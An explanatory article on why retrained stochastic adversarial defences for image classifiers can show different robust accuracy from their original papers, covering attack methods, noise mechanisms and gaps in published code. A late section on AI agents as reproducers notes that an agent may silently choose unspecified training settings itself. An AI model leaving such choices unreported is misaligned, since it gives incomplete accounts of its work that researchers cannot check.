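# Retraining stochastic adversarial defences from published code: why robust accuracy can differ from the original paper

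## Stochastic defences and what robust accuracy measures

A stochastic defence is a classifier, usually an image-recognition network, that adds fresh random noise to its inputs, weights or internal activations each time it makes a prediction. Researchers build these classifiers to resist adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly so that the model misclassifies them. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on how far the attacker may alter each input.

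Researchers often need a robust accuracy figure for someone else's defence, and many retrain the model to get it. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) tested a new attack on four stochastic defences from earlier papers. They note at the end of Appendix D that they retrained every stochastic model, following the original published instructions "when available", and that their scores may therefore differ from those in the original papers.

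Suppose a defence has 50% robust accuracy in its own paper and 40% after another team retrains it. The second team may have trained a poor copy, or it may have used a stronger attack, in which case the original 50% was too high. The two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which happened, and the defence's ranking against others depends on the answer. Researchers who propose attacks have a similar problem, because they measure an attack by how far it lowers the robust accuracy of a model they trained themselves.

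### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacker's limit

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ under some measure of distance and that the model labels incorrectly. For the defences here, the usual distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once within this limit.

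The limit is part of the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the defence's claims. Most evaluations of stochastic defences assume a white-box attacker, who has the full network and its weights. The attacker also knows the distribution of the noise, but not the values the model will draw next.

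Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. For robust accuracy, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended models, give a strict definition: the fraction of test points on which the classifier $f$ predicts the right class for every permitted perturbation $\delta$. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, that is

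$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails.

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on the true figure, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. A weak attack, or a good one with a badly chosen step size, therefore makes a model look more robust than it is. Published robust accuracy always depends on the attack as well as the model.

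Noise complicates the definition further, because a stochastic classifier may label the same image correctly on one pass and wrongly on the next. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard partly for this reason, and partly because noise makes standard attacks much less effective. They say they will lift the restriction if someone develops a reliable standard test. An evaluator can instead estimate how likely the model is to err under the worst permitted perturbation, but still has to choose how to count correct answers. If the model classifies an altered image correctly on 70% of its noise draws, the image has a 70% chance of counting as correct in a single-pass test, but less than a 3% chance if the test requires ten correct passes in a row.

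### PGD, EoT and gradients that mislead

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted region after each one. He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, write the update as

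$$\hat{x}^{k} = \Pi_{P_\epsilon(x)}\Big(\hat{x}^{k-1} + a\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(g(\hat{x}^{k-1};\theta),\,t)\big)\Big).$$

Here $g$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $t$ is the correct label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $a$ is the step size. $\Pi$ is the projection, which under the $\ell_\infty$ limit clips every colour value to within $\epsilon$ of its original level. With $\epsilon = 8/255$ and the step size of 0.01 that Eustratiadis and colleagues used in 2022, a value can reach the limit in four steps. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing, since the attacker increases the loss by descending on its negative.

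PGD is a standard method, but it has more than one version. He and colleagues describe it as starting from the clean image, while in the 2022 paper it starts from a random point inside the permitted region.

Against a stochastic defence, PGD meets a practical difficulty. The gradient depends on the noise in that particular pass, and a second pass on the same image gives a different gradient, so a step based on one draw may go the wrong way. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) deals with this by averaging over $n$ draws:

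$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(h^{i}_\theta(x),\,c\big),$$

where $h^{i}_\theta$ is the network under the $i$-th draw of noise and $c$ is the correct class. The attacker then puts the sign of $\omega$ into the PGD update in place of the sign of a single gradient. The method works because the gradient of an expected value equals the expected value of the gradient, so the average approaches the direction that raises the loss across all draws. It also multiplies the work, since an attack with 100 steps and 16 draws needs 1,600 gradient computations for every batch of images.

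Athalye and colleagues developed their attacks because many defences appeared robust only because attacks lacked a usable gradient. In this situation, called gradient obfuscation, adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient does not find them. Some defences include operations that have no proper derivative, which "shatters" the gradient. Others use a very long chain of computation, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. Defences that add random noise make the gradient stochastic, which attacks can address with EoT.

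In 2022 Eustratiadis and colleagues argued that stochastic defences often have another problem that EoT does not fix. Averaging over noise gives a better gradient at the point $x$ but no information about the gradient at neighbouring points. If the loss surface is rugged, the attack can still keep changing direction from step to step. Their attack also averages over randomly shifted copies of the image, which smooths the surface before each step.

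The main dispute about stochastic defences is how much of their robust accuracy is genuine. He et al. argue that noise during training works mainly as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting its training images too closely. According to the 2022 paper, reduced overfitting does play a part, and the rugged surface accounts for some of the remaining advantage. The two explanations are compatible, and a robust accuracy figure alone does not separate their effects.

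Adversarial training is a way of building a defence rather than of testing one. During training, the developer replaces or supplements the ordinary images with adversarial examples made on the spot against the current state of the network. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its usual form as a problem with two nested parts:

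$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

The inner part of adversarial training searches for the permitted perturbation that increases the loss most, which PGD finds approximately. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. With seven PGD steps, each training batch requires seven extra gradient computations before the weights are updated.

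### How the four defences add noise

The four stochastic defences in the 2022 comparison all add normally distributed noise, and training sets its strength. They differ in where they add the noise and in what stops training from shrinking it to zero.

**Parametric Noise Injection (PNI)** adds noise to each value $v_{l,i}$ in layer $l$:

$$\tilde{v}_{l,i} = v_{l,i} + \alpha_l\,\eta_{l,i}, \qquad \eta_{l,i}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_l^2).$$

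The values can be inputs, activations or weights, and He and colleagues use the weights by default. The standard deviation $\sigma_l$ is that of the layer's own values, so a layer with widely spread weights gets proportionally more noise. Training learns only one new parameter per layer, the noise scale $\alpha_l$. He and colleagues combine PNI with PGD adversarial training and give equal weight to the losses on clean and adversarial images. They also keep the noise on while PGD generates the training examples, and they report that the noise scales don't train properly otherwise. Someone retraining the defence could easily miss this detail, because adversarial training on an ordinary network works without it.

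**Learn2Perturb (L2P)** gives every feature its own scale. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, add the noise to the output of each convolution, the operation by which an image network scans for local patterns:

$$P_l(X_l;W_l,\theta_l) = f_l(X_l,W_l) + \theta_l\cdot\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

In this formula $W_l$ holds the layer's weights and $\theta_l$ its noise scales, one for each element of the output. A layer that produces 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 would have 65,536 of them, where PNI has one. Since plain training would push all these scales towards zero, Jeddi and colleagues add a term to the loss:

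$$\mathcal{L}\big(P(X;W,\theta),T\big) + \gamma\, g(\theta), \qquad g(\theta) = -\frac{\theta^{1/2}}{\tau}.$$

Larger noise lowers $g$, so the term rewards larger noise. The divisor $\tau$ grows over the epochs (passes through the training data), so the reward fades.

The weights and the noise scales have opposing effects, and L2P updates them in alternating steps, keeping one set fixed while it updates the other. No noise scale may fall below a set minimum. L2P adds the noise only after 20 epochs of training without it. Jeddi and colleagues also use PGD adversarial training.

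**SE-SNN**, short for simple and effective stochastic neural network, makes the noise depend on the image. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Effective Stochastic Neural Networks*, replace a layer's fixed output with a mean and a standard deviation, both computed from the output $h$ of the layer before, and then draw the actual value:

$$z = f_\mu(h) + \varepsilon\, f_\sigma(h), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

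In their tests against attacks, only one layer works this way: the penultimate one, just before the final classification. The loss has an added term that rewards high entropy, which for a normal distribution just means a large standard deviation. Over $N$ images and $K$ neurons, with $\sigma_{i,j}$ the standard deviation of neuron $j$ on image $i$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\omega}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big(b-\log\sigma_{i,j}\big)_+ .$$

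The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, so the penalty on a neuron is zero once its noise passes the threshold set by $b$. The weight $\omega$ balances the two terms. Neurons that matter for telling the classes apart tend to have low noise despite the penalty, while the others become very noisy. The attack tests in that paper use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a small fully connected network. The 2022 comparison uses the same kind of layer in much deeper networks and on colour photographs.

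**WCA-Net** also adds its noise at the penultimate layer, but the noise values are correlated with one another. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2021), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, define the model as

$$h(x) = W\big(f(x)+z\big)+b, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma), \quad \Sigma = LL^{T}.$$

Here $f$ is everything up to the penultimate layer, and $W$ and $b$ are the weights and bias of the final classifier. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how strongly each pair of noise values varies together. Training adjusts the triangular matrix $L$, because any product $LL^{T}$ is a valid covariance matrix.

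The reason for correlated noise comes from a short argument about a two-class model with weight vector $w$. Its score is normally distributed, with variance $w^{T}\Sigma w$. Suppose that no permitted attack can move the noise-free score by more than $\Delta$. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the shift is at most $\Delta/\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma w}$, and the cumulative normal curve is never steeper than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. The attack therefore raises the probability of an error by at most

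$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^{T}\Sigma w}}.$$

More noise along the direction of the classifier's weights makes this bound smaller. The training loss follows from it, with one alignment term for each of the $C$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln\big(w_i^{T}\Sigma w_i\big) + \lambda\, w^{T}w.$$

The last term stops training from raising the alignment term just by making the weights larger. The bound covers only the gap between clean and attacked performance, which would be almost zero for a model so noisy that it guesses at random. The classification loss therefore has to keep the noise from growing too large.

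As proposed, PNI and L2P require adversarial training. SE-SNN and WCA-Net train on clean images alone, although both teams also tried adversarial training as an option. Retraining PNI or L2P therefore requires reproducing an attack inside the training loop, with its own step size, step count and treatment of noise, and a mistake there changes the final weights. When SE-SNN or WCA-Net is trained on clean images, a mistake in the attack can affect only the measured robust accuracy.

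### Four ways to repeat a published figure

People use "reproduce" for several activities that test different things.

**Testing a released checkpoint** means downloading the published weights and attacking them. This can confirm the reported figure for that model or show that a stronger attack lowers it. Because the weights are the same, any difference from the reported figure must come from the measurement. This test cannot show whether a new training run would produce an equally good model. Carlini and colleagues urge authors to release the exact model they evaluated, since a different one makes comparison with the paper much less useful. RobustBench's maintainers run the standard attack on submitted models themselves and offer more than 80 of them for download. Its ban on randomised classifiers excludes stochastic defences, so anyone who wants to compare them has to find models elsewhere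 or train new ones.

**Rerunning released code** means training a new model with the authors' program and settings. If its robust accuracy matches the reported figure, this confirms that the published code produces a model of about the reported quality. Matches over several training seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) make it unlikely that the original was a lucky run. However, a rerun also repeats the authors' mistakes. If their evaluation script runs too weak an attack, the rerun will produce the same inflated figure.

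**Retraining from instructions** means applying the settings from the paper or its accompanying notes in one's own training program, often with a different network. Success shows that the written account is sufficient. Failure is harder to interpret, because the retrainer had to guess every omitted setting. Carlini and colleagues point out that an eight-page conference paper often cannot specify a defence completely, and they regard the source code as the definitive reference.

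**Reimplementing** means writing new code for the defence from its description. If the new code reproduces the published robust accuracy, that is the best evidence that the idea works as described and that the result does not depend on an accident in one program. A lower result is weak evidence against the defence, since the new code may contain a bug. The work is also slow. Athalye and colleagues wrote and released their own versions of the defences they attacked in 2018, and according to Carlini and colleagues this took five times as long as the security evaluation that followed.

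An earlier version of *Parametric Noise Injection* (PNI; Rakin, He and Fan, 2018) misprints the formula for the noise's standard deviation, leaving the deviations from the mean unsquared. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so a defence coded exactly as printed would have no noise. Most programmers would probably notice this, but they could copy a less obvious error in a less familiar formula into their code.

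The note in Appendix D describes retraining from instructions, but Eustratiadis and colleagues do not name the defences that lacked instructions or say what they did in those cases. They also knew some of the four defences much better than others. All four people who wrote the 2022 paper had written the WCA-Net paper together, and two of them had co-written the SE-SNN paper, whereas PNI and L2P came from other groups. If a retrained score for PNI or L2P differs from the original, gaps in the written instructions are more likely to be the cause than they would be for WCA-Net.

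## Getting the published code to run and filling the gaps

The published code for a defence sometimes runs as it is. More often, whoever retrains the defence has to repair the code or use the paper to write the missing parts. Both the repairs and any guesses about the missing parts can change the resulting model.

### How often released code still runs

To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a test of whether AI models can break published defences, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed many defences whose code ran. They began with almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to the preprint server arXiv over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and the language model GPT-4o cut those to 1,652 that might describe a defence. The team then dropped papers with no link to public code and checked the rest by hand. This left 211 papers that definitely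 proposed a defence, came with code and differed enough from one another to include.

They tried to run the code from the 211 papers, but most still failed after a few hours' work on each, leaving 46 papers (22%). Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the libraries or training a new model. For example, some code needs version 0.11 of TensorFlow, a very early release of that machine-learning library.

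Carlini and colleagues say they aren't claiming that these papers contain errors, since in many cases they couldn't set up a suitable Python environment. The 22% isn't a good estimate for the whole field, because the 211 papers exclude every defence without public code and many close variants of adversarial training, which the team considered too similar to one another. A researcher who needs one particular defence might also spend a week on it rather than a few hours.

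The 46 successes also need some caution, because code can run without matching the published robust accuracy. The team warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defences, so a successful attack on one of their copies doesn't show whether the original works.

Of the causes listed, missing training instructions are probably the most dangerous for someone retraining a defence. An outdated library usually produces an error message, but training with the wrong settings still runs to the end and produces a model, and lower robust accuracy may be the only sign of a problem.

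### Rebuilding a defence without its code

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes in unusual detail the work of rebuilding Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that passes each image through a random sequence of transformations before classifying it. The BaRT team had published code snippets in an appendix but no complete program. Mahmood and colleagues wrote to them and followed their advice as closely as they could.

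The snippets relied on a version of scikit-image, an image-processing library, that was incompatible with the team's other software, so the team used the closest compatible version. The code for a denoising transformation was no longer valid in that version, and they rewrote it with less randomness in its settings. BaRT's developers confirmed that their code failed with newer versions of the library. Certain rare sequences of transformations also produced images with invalid values. The team drew a new sequence whenever this happened, which was for 47 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

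Mahmood and colleagues checked that the 47 redraws had a negligible effect on the defence's randomness. The denoising change is more worrying, because BaRT depends on being unpredictable and the repair made one part of it more predictable. Updating code can change a defence in this way, so recreating the old software environment is usually safer, though it wasn't possible here.

Mahmood and colleagues also had to decide how to train the model on CIFAR-10, which the BaRT paper hadn't used. The BaRT paper started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it for 50 more epochs on transformed images. Mahmood and colleagues first copied this approach with a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, and got 62.65% clean accuracy. They then trained a new network on transformed images from the start, for 200 epochs, and got 70.53%.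 The same network without any defence reached 92.78%.

The published recipe gave the worse model, by almost eight percentage points. Robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. A team that stopped after the first attempt would therefore have tested a version of BaRT with a much lower limit on its robust accuracy, and could have reported the result as a weakness of the defence.

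The reason for the gap isn't certain. In the first attempt the network classified 98.87% of its training images correctly, so it had overfitted badly. If the team transformed each training image once and reused the result in every epoch, the network could have memorised the transformed images. The second attempt also combined the transformations with data augmentation, which makes small random changes to the training images. The first attempt used augmentation in the 200 ordinary epochs but perhaps not in the 50 that followed.

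One of the four defences in the 2022 comparison had a similar problem. In *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a defence closely related to SE-SNN and wanted to compare the two. They wrote that SE-SNN had no official code and no published result for ResNet-18, the network they were using. Instead of rebuilding it, they copied a figure from the WCA-Net paper. That paper gives SE-SNN's accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack but leaves the PGD column blank, so they had no PGD figure for the defence they considered closest to their own.

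### What a description of a stochastic defence has to include

Retraining a stochastic defence requires a description of its noise, in addition to the list of layers and training schedule needed for an ordinary network. Papers often leave out part of this description. The table compares the PNI, L2P and WCA-Net papers.

| What a retrainer needs to know | PNI | L2P | WCA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where noise enters | weights of every layer | outputs of network blocks | penultimate layer |
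| Starting noise scale | 0.25 | a symbol, no value | no value |
| Lower bound on the noise | none | a symbol, no value | none |
| When noise starts | no separate start | after 20 epochs | with the rest of training |
| Noise draws within a batch | shared by all images | unclear | unclear |
| Noise during testing | on | on | on, one draw |
| Normalisation of the image | fixed layer in the network | fixed layer in the network | no details |

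The name of a defence doesn't always specify where the noise enters the model. He et al. tested PNI on weights, on the inputs and outputs of layers, and on the image alone. Robust accuracy under PGD ranged from 43.25% to 45.94%, and was highest with weight noise. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) covers PNI on weights and on layer outputs, with noise scales set per layer, per channel or per element. Two papers' results for "PNI" can therefore be for different models. The 2022 paper also repeats a misprint from the 2018 version of the PNI paper, which omits a square from the formula for the noise's standard deviation.

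Weight decay pulls parameters slightly towards zero at each training step. He and colleagues switch it off for PNI's noise scales because it tends to shrink the noise away, and Jeddi and colleagues do the same for L2P. Common training programs apply weight decay to all parameters unless the programmer excludes some, so a retrainer who overlooks this will weaken the noise in these defences. WCA-Net needs the opposite setting because its loss keeps falling as the noise grows, so Eustratiadis and colleagues apply weight decay to the noise covariance to limit it.

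Starting WCA-Net's training with no noise will cause an error or a meaningless loss at the first step. The loss contains the logarithm of $w_i^{T}\Sigma w_i$, which is minus infinity when the noise covariance $\Sigma$ is zero.

Eustratiadis and colleagues tried training the network without noise, freezing its weights, and then training the noise. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from 71.4% to 41.6%. They explain that the weights and the noise have to adapt to each other, which can't happen if the weights are frozen. L2P also starts without noise, but it keeps training the weights after the noise is added. A description such as "we add noise after initial training" could mean either procedure.

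Adversarial training also requires choosing whether to keep the noise on while generating the training examples. He and colleagues measured 45.94% robust accuracy for PNI with the noise on and 18.11% with it off. In the failed run, the noise scale of one layer grew to 5.856, while almost all the others stayed close to zero.

PyTorch, the library behind PNI and L2P, lets programmers switch a network between a training mode and an evaluation mode. Evaluation mode turns off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. A programmer who treats a defence's noise like dropout will turn it off for testing as well. In the PNI paper, testing the same trained network without its noise lowered robust accuracy from 45.94% to 31.45%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.89% to 85.48%. An ordinary adversarially trained network of the same kind reached 39.14% robust accuracy.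 A retrainer who made this mistake would therefore find PNI less robust than ordinary adversarial training, and the clean accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The same mistake can spoil training, because many programs switch to evaluation mode while they generate adversarial examples. If the noise depends on the mode, this switch produces the setting that gave 18.11%, without an error message.

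A network trained without noise may fail when even a little is added at test time. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test-time noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 reduced one network to random guessing, and that training with noise restored its clean accuracy. Retrainers therefore can't expect to reproduce the published model by adding noise to an existing network or raising the noise level after training.

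Programs classify images in batches, and they may draw noise once for the whole batch or separately for each image. PNI's default version draws once per batch, since all the images in a batch pass through the same noisy weights. L2P and WCA-Net add noise to the activations, so the programmer can choose either option. For a fixed set of altered images, the expected accuracy is the same either way, but the measured accuracy varies more when images share a draw. A test on 10,000 images in batches of 128 uses 10,000 draws if each image gets its own, and 79 if each batch shares one.

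**Normalisation.** Networks usually train better on colour values normalised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. PNI and L2P do this in a fixed first layer, so the attacker alters the original image and the limit of 8/255 applies to that image. Many other programs normalise the images as they load them. If the attack then works on the normalised values and nobody converts the limit, the attack is much too weak. The standard deviation of each colour in CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so normalising multiplies differences by about four. A limit of 8/255 on normalised values therefore allows a change of only about 2/255 in the original image.

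PGD normally tries to move the model's prediction away from the correct label. When He and colleagues make training examples for PNI, they replace the correct label with the network's own prediction on the clean image. They do this to prevent "label leaking", in which the altered image gives away information about the correct answer. A standard PGD routine has to be changed to do the same.

### Filling the gaps in Learn2Perturb

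The L2P paper describes the training in some detail, including the number of epochs (350), the batch size, the learning rates and the weight of the noise reward ($\gamma = 10^{-4}$), but a careful reader would still have to make several decisions.

In the main text, Jeddi and colleagues place noise after each convolution. But in the supplement they explain that for ResNets, which they used in all their experiments, they placed it only at the output of each block, to save parameters and time. A standard ResNet-18 has eight blocks with two main convolutions each, so someone retraining the defence from the main text alone would build a network with about twice as many noisy layers.

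The starting noise scale and the minimum scale appear in the pseudocode as $\theta_0$ and $\theta_{min}$, with no values for either. Their importance comes from the shape of the reward. The reward term is $g(\theta) = -\theta^{1/2}/\tau$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} = -\frac{1}{2\tau\,\theta^{1/2}}.$$

The upward push on a noise scale therefore gets stronger as the scale gets smaller. At $\theta = 0.0001$ it is ten times as strong as at $\theta = 0.01$, and at zero it is infinite. The minimum keeps the scale above zero and limits how hard the reward can push on the smallest scales. Training with a minimum of 0.0001 may well produce different noise from training with a minimum of 0.01.

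The reward fades as $\tau$ grows. Jeddi and colleagues define $\tau$ as a harmonic series, $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, tied to the epoch in which noise begins. After 330 epochs with noise, such a sum is about 6.4, so the reward would still have roughly a sixth of its original strength at the end of training. A retrainer who made it fade to zero would be using a different training schedule from the original.

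There is also a mismatch between the loss and the pseudocode. The loss adds the noise reward to the classification loss. The obvious way to program this is to hand the sum to an optimiser, which multiplies the gradient of both terms by the learning rate. In the pseudocode the learning rate multiplies only the gradient of the classification loss:

$$\theta^{t} \leftarrow \theta^{t-1} - lr\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} - \gamma\,\nabla_\theta g(\theta^{t-1}).$$

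The learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 and then 0.001. If the noise scales follow the same schedule, the reward in the obvious implementation is 10 times weaker than in the pseudocode at the start of training and 1,000 times weaker at the end. Both the obvious implementation and one that follows the pseudocode are defensible readings of the paper.

L2P alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise. Jeddi and colleagues say that the number of steps before each switch can depend on the application, but they don't give the number they used, so the program could switch after every batch or after every epoch.

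A low score from a retrained L2P therefore means little unless the retrainer has tried more than one way of filling the gaps. Five gaps with two options each already make 32 programs, so it makes sense to start with the choices that change the noise most, which here are probably the minimum scale and the treatment of the learning rate.

### Checking the code against the paper

Public code can settle many of these questions. The PNI and WCA-Net papers each link to a public repository. Jeddi and colleagues wrote in the L2P supplement that they would release their code once a conference had accepted the paper.

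The PNI repository is *CVPR 2019 PNI* (He, Rakin and Fan, 2019). Its instructions agree with the paper on the main points: noise on the weights, one scale per layer, a normalisation layer inside the network, and the network's own predictions as labels for the attack. The accuracy figures for this default version are also identical to the paper's.

The instructions include a setting that the 2018 version of the paper doesn't mention. By default, the code delays adversarial training by five epochs. Someone who retrains PNI from that version of the paper will instead use adversarial training from the first epoch, so their training will differ from that of someone who runs the code, though neither has made an error. The effect may be small, but it's easy to check because the delay is a single option in the training script.

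The repository also contains results for two other versions of PNI, with a separate noise scale for each channel or each element:

| Version of PNI (ResNet-20, CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| One scale per layer (default) | 84.89% | 45.94% |
| One scale per channel | 85.17% | 48.40% |
| One scale per element | 80.69% | 49.07% |

The user switches between them by editing a word in the code that defines a layer. Someone who trains from a copy that an earlier user edited could get a robust accuracy about three percentage points away from the paper's without changing anything themselves.

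Before the code will start, the user has to replace file paths in the scripts that point to one author's own computer. The instructions ask for Python 3.6 and for PyTorch 0.4.1 or newer, although a much newer PyTorch may behave differently. It is better to install from the file that He et al. also provide, which lists the dependencies more precisely.

Anyone retraining WCA-Net has to rely more on the code, because the paper doesn't give the number of epochs, the optimiser or the starting covariance. Eustratiadis and colleagues do give the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and they explain how they chose the first two. They also describe two ways to keep the weights and noise from growing too large. Robust accuracy was 71.4% with a penalty in the loss and 53.2% with a fixed limit.

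A repository can change after its paper appears. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues warn in *A2SNN* (2020), an early version of the WCA-Net code, that they are still working on the program, and they advise users to download the latest version each time. That is sensible advice for using the method, but the latest version may be the wrong one for repeating a published result. A public copy of the repository has no numbered releases, so a version can be identified only by its commit hash, the identifier that the version-control system Git assigns to each saved change. Retrainers should report the hash of the commit they used.

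When the paper and the code disagree, the code is usually the better guide to how the authors got their results, provided it dates from the time of the experiments. If the difference affects the noise, training a model with each version is safer than choosing one.

### What a checkpoint can and can't fill in

A released checkpoint can fill some of the gaps in a paper. It stores the learned noise scales, so a retrainer can see which layers have noise and whether each layer has one scale or thousands. Running the checkpoint through one's own test program is also a good way to check that program before spending days on training. If the published robust accuracy is 46% and the test gives 31%, the noise may be switched off.

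However, the checkpoint contains only the result of training. It doesn't record that L2P ran for 20 epochs without noise or that PNI delayed adversarial training by five epochs. It also lacks part of the test procedure, because the instruction to keep the noise on is in the code, not in the stored weights.

Published noise scales can partly replace a missing checkpoint as a reference for retraining. He et al. list the final scale for every layer of a PNI network. In the successful run, the first five layers have scales between 0.049 and 0.771, and the later ones are mostly below 0.01. In a run without adversarial training, every scale is below 0.01. If the scales in the first five layers of a retrained network are all near zero, the training program probably contains a mistake, which the retrainer can detect without running any attacks.

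### AI agents as reproducers

AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and respond to the output, might take over the work of repairing old code and searching a paper for missing settings. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents a paper and a working implementation of its defence, and asked for adversarial examples that would defeat it. They used 51 implementations from the 46 papers, as well as 24 exercises from a Google self-study course that Carlini had co-written. The exercises have clean, simple code.

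An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the teaching exercises but only 13% of the research code. The agent that did best on research code succeeded on 21% of it and 54% of the exercises. The exercises are also based on defences from the literature, so much of the gap is probably due to research code being untidy. These results date from early 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

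The benchmark also doesn't test the step at which most of the 211 papers failed, because the team had installed and run every defence before the agents saw it. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that Carlini and colleagues mention, tests more directly whether agents can reproduce research code.

A capable agent could save a retrainer many hours of installation work and train several interpretations of an unclear training recipe side by side. It could also hide gaps in the recipe. For example, if it finds no value for L2P's minimum noise scale, it can pick one itself, and the training run will finish normally. The retrainer should ask the agent for a list of every setting it chose itself or changed to make the code run, and should publish that list with the results.

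## Training again: the choices that move robust accuracy

Two people can train the same defence from the same instructions and get models whose robust accuracy differs by several percentage points. Most of the causes affect any adversarially trained network, but one is specific to stochastic defences, namely the amount of noise left in the network when training ends.

### Why learned noise shrinks

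An ordinary training loss penalises only classification errors. Noise causes errors, so training can lower the loss by lowering the noise. Take one activation $v$ with noise scale $\theta$, and noise $\eta$ with mean zero and variance one. For small $\theta$ the expected loss is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(v+\theta\eta)\big] \approx \mathcal{L}(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}h\,\theta^2,$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss at $v$. The curvature is usually positive in a trained network, so the loss rises with $\theta$ and each gradient step makes $\theta$ slightly smaller. The scale shrinks towards zero without quite reaching it.

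When He et al. trained a PNI network on clean images only, its noise scales shrank from 0.25 to below 0.01. The network classified 92.11% of clean images correctly, but none under PGD attack.

Adversarial training counteracts this shrinkage of the noise, because noise also weakens the attack and so lowers the loss on adversarial images. PNI's final noise level is a compromise between the two effects, and probably depends on the weight of clean images in the loss (half, by default) and the strength of the training attack.

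The compromise may also shift during training. Jeddi and colleagues plotted the average noise scale of a PNI network by epoch and found that it fell close to zero even with adversarial training. They concluded that PNI needs the right number of epochs. They were promoting a rival method, L2P, but *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* provides some independent support from tests on a defence called RobustNet. RobustNet's developers set the noise by hand, at 0.2 for the input and 0.1 for later layers. Learning the noise as PNI does usually made it too small and the network much less robust.

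### What sets the noise in L2P and WCA-Net

L2P's loss includes a reward for noise, $\gamma\,\theta^{1/2}/\tau$. If the cost of noise is the $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$ above, the two balance where $h\theta = \gamma/(2\tau\theta^{1/2})$, which gives

$$\theta^{*} = \Big(\frac{\gamma}{2\tau h}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

This is only a rough guide, because adversarial training changes how much noise raises the loss, but it shows how the schedule matters. As $\tau$ grows from 1 to about 6.4 during training, the balance point falls by a factor of about 3.4. The two readings of L2P's learning rate give reward strengths that differ by a factor of 1,000 at the end of training, which would change the balance point by a factor of 100. The minimum noise scale, which the paper does not specify, could then determine the final noise in many places.

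Jeddi and colleagues also tried updating the noise with only the reward, which removes the downward push from the classification loss. On ResNet-18, clean accuracy fell from 85.30% to 82.46% and robust accuracy from 56.06% to 53.33%. A retrainer who accidentally blocks the gradient from the classification loss to the noise would therefore lose almost three points on both measures.

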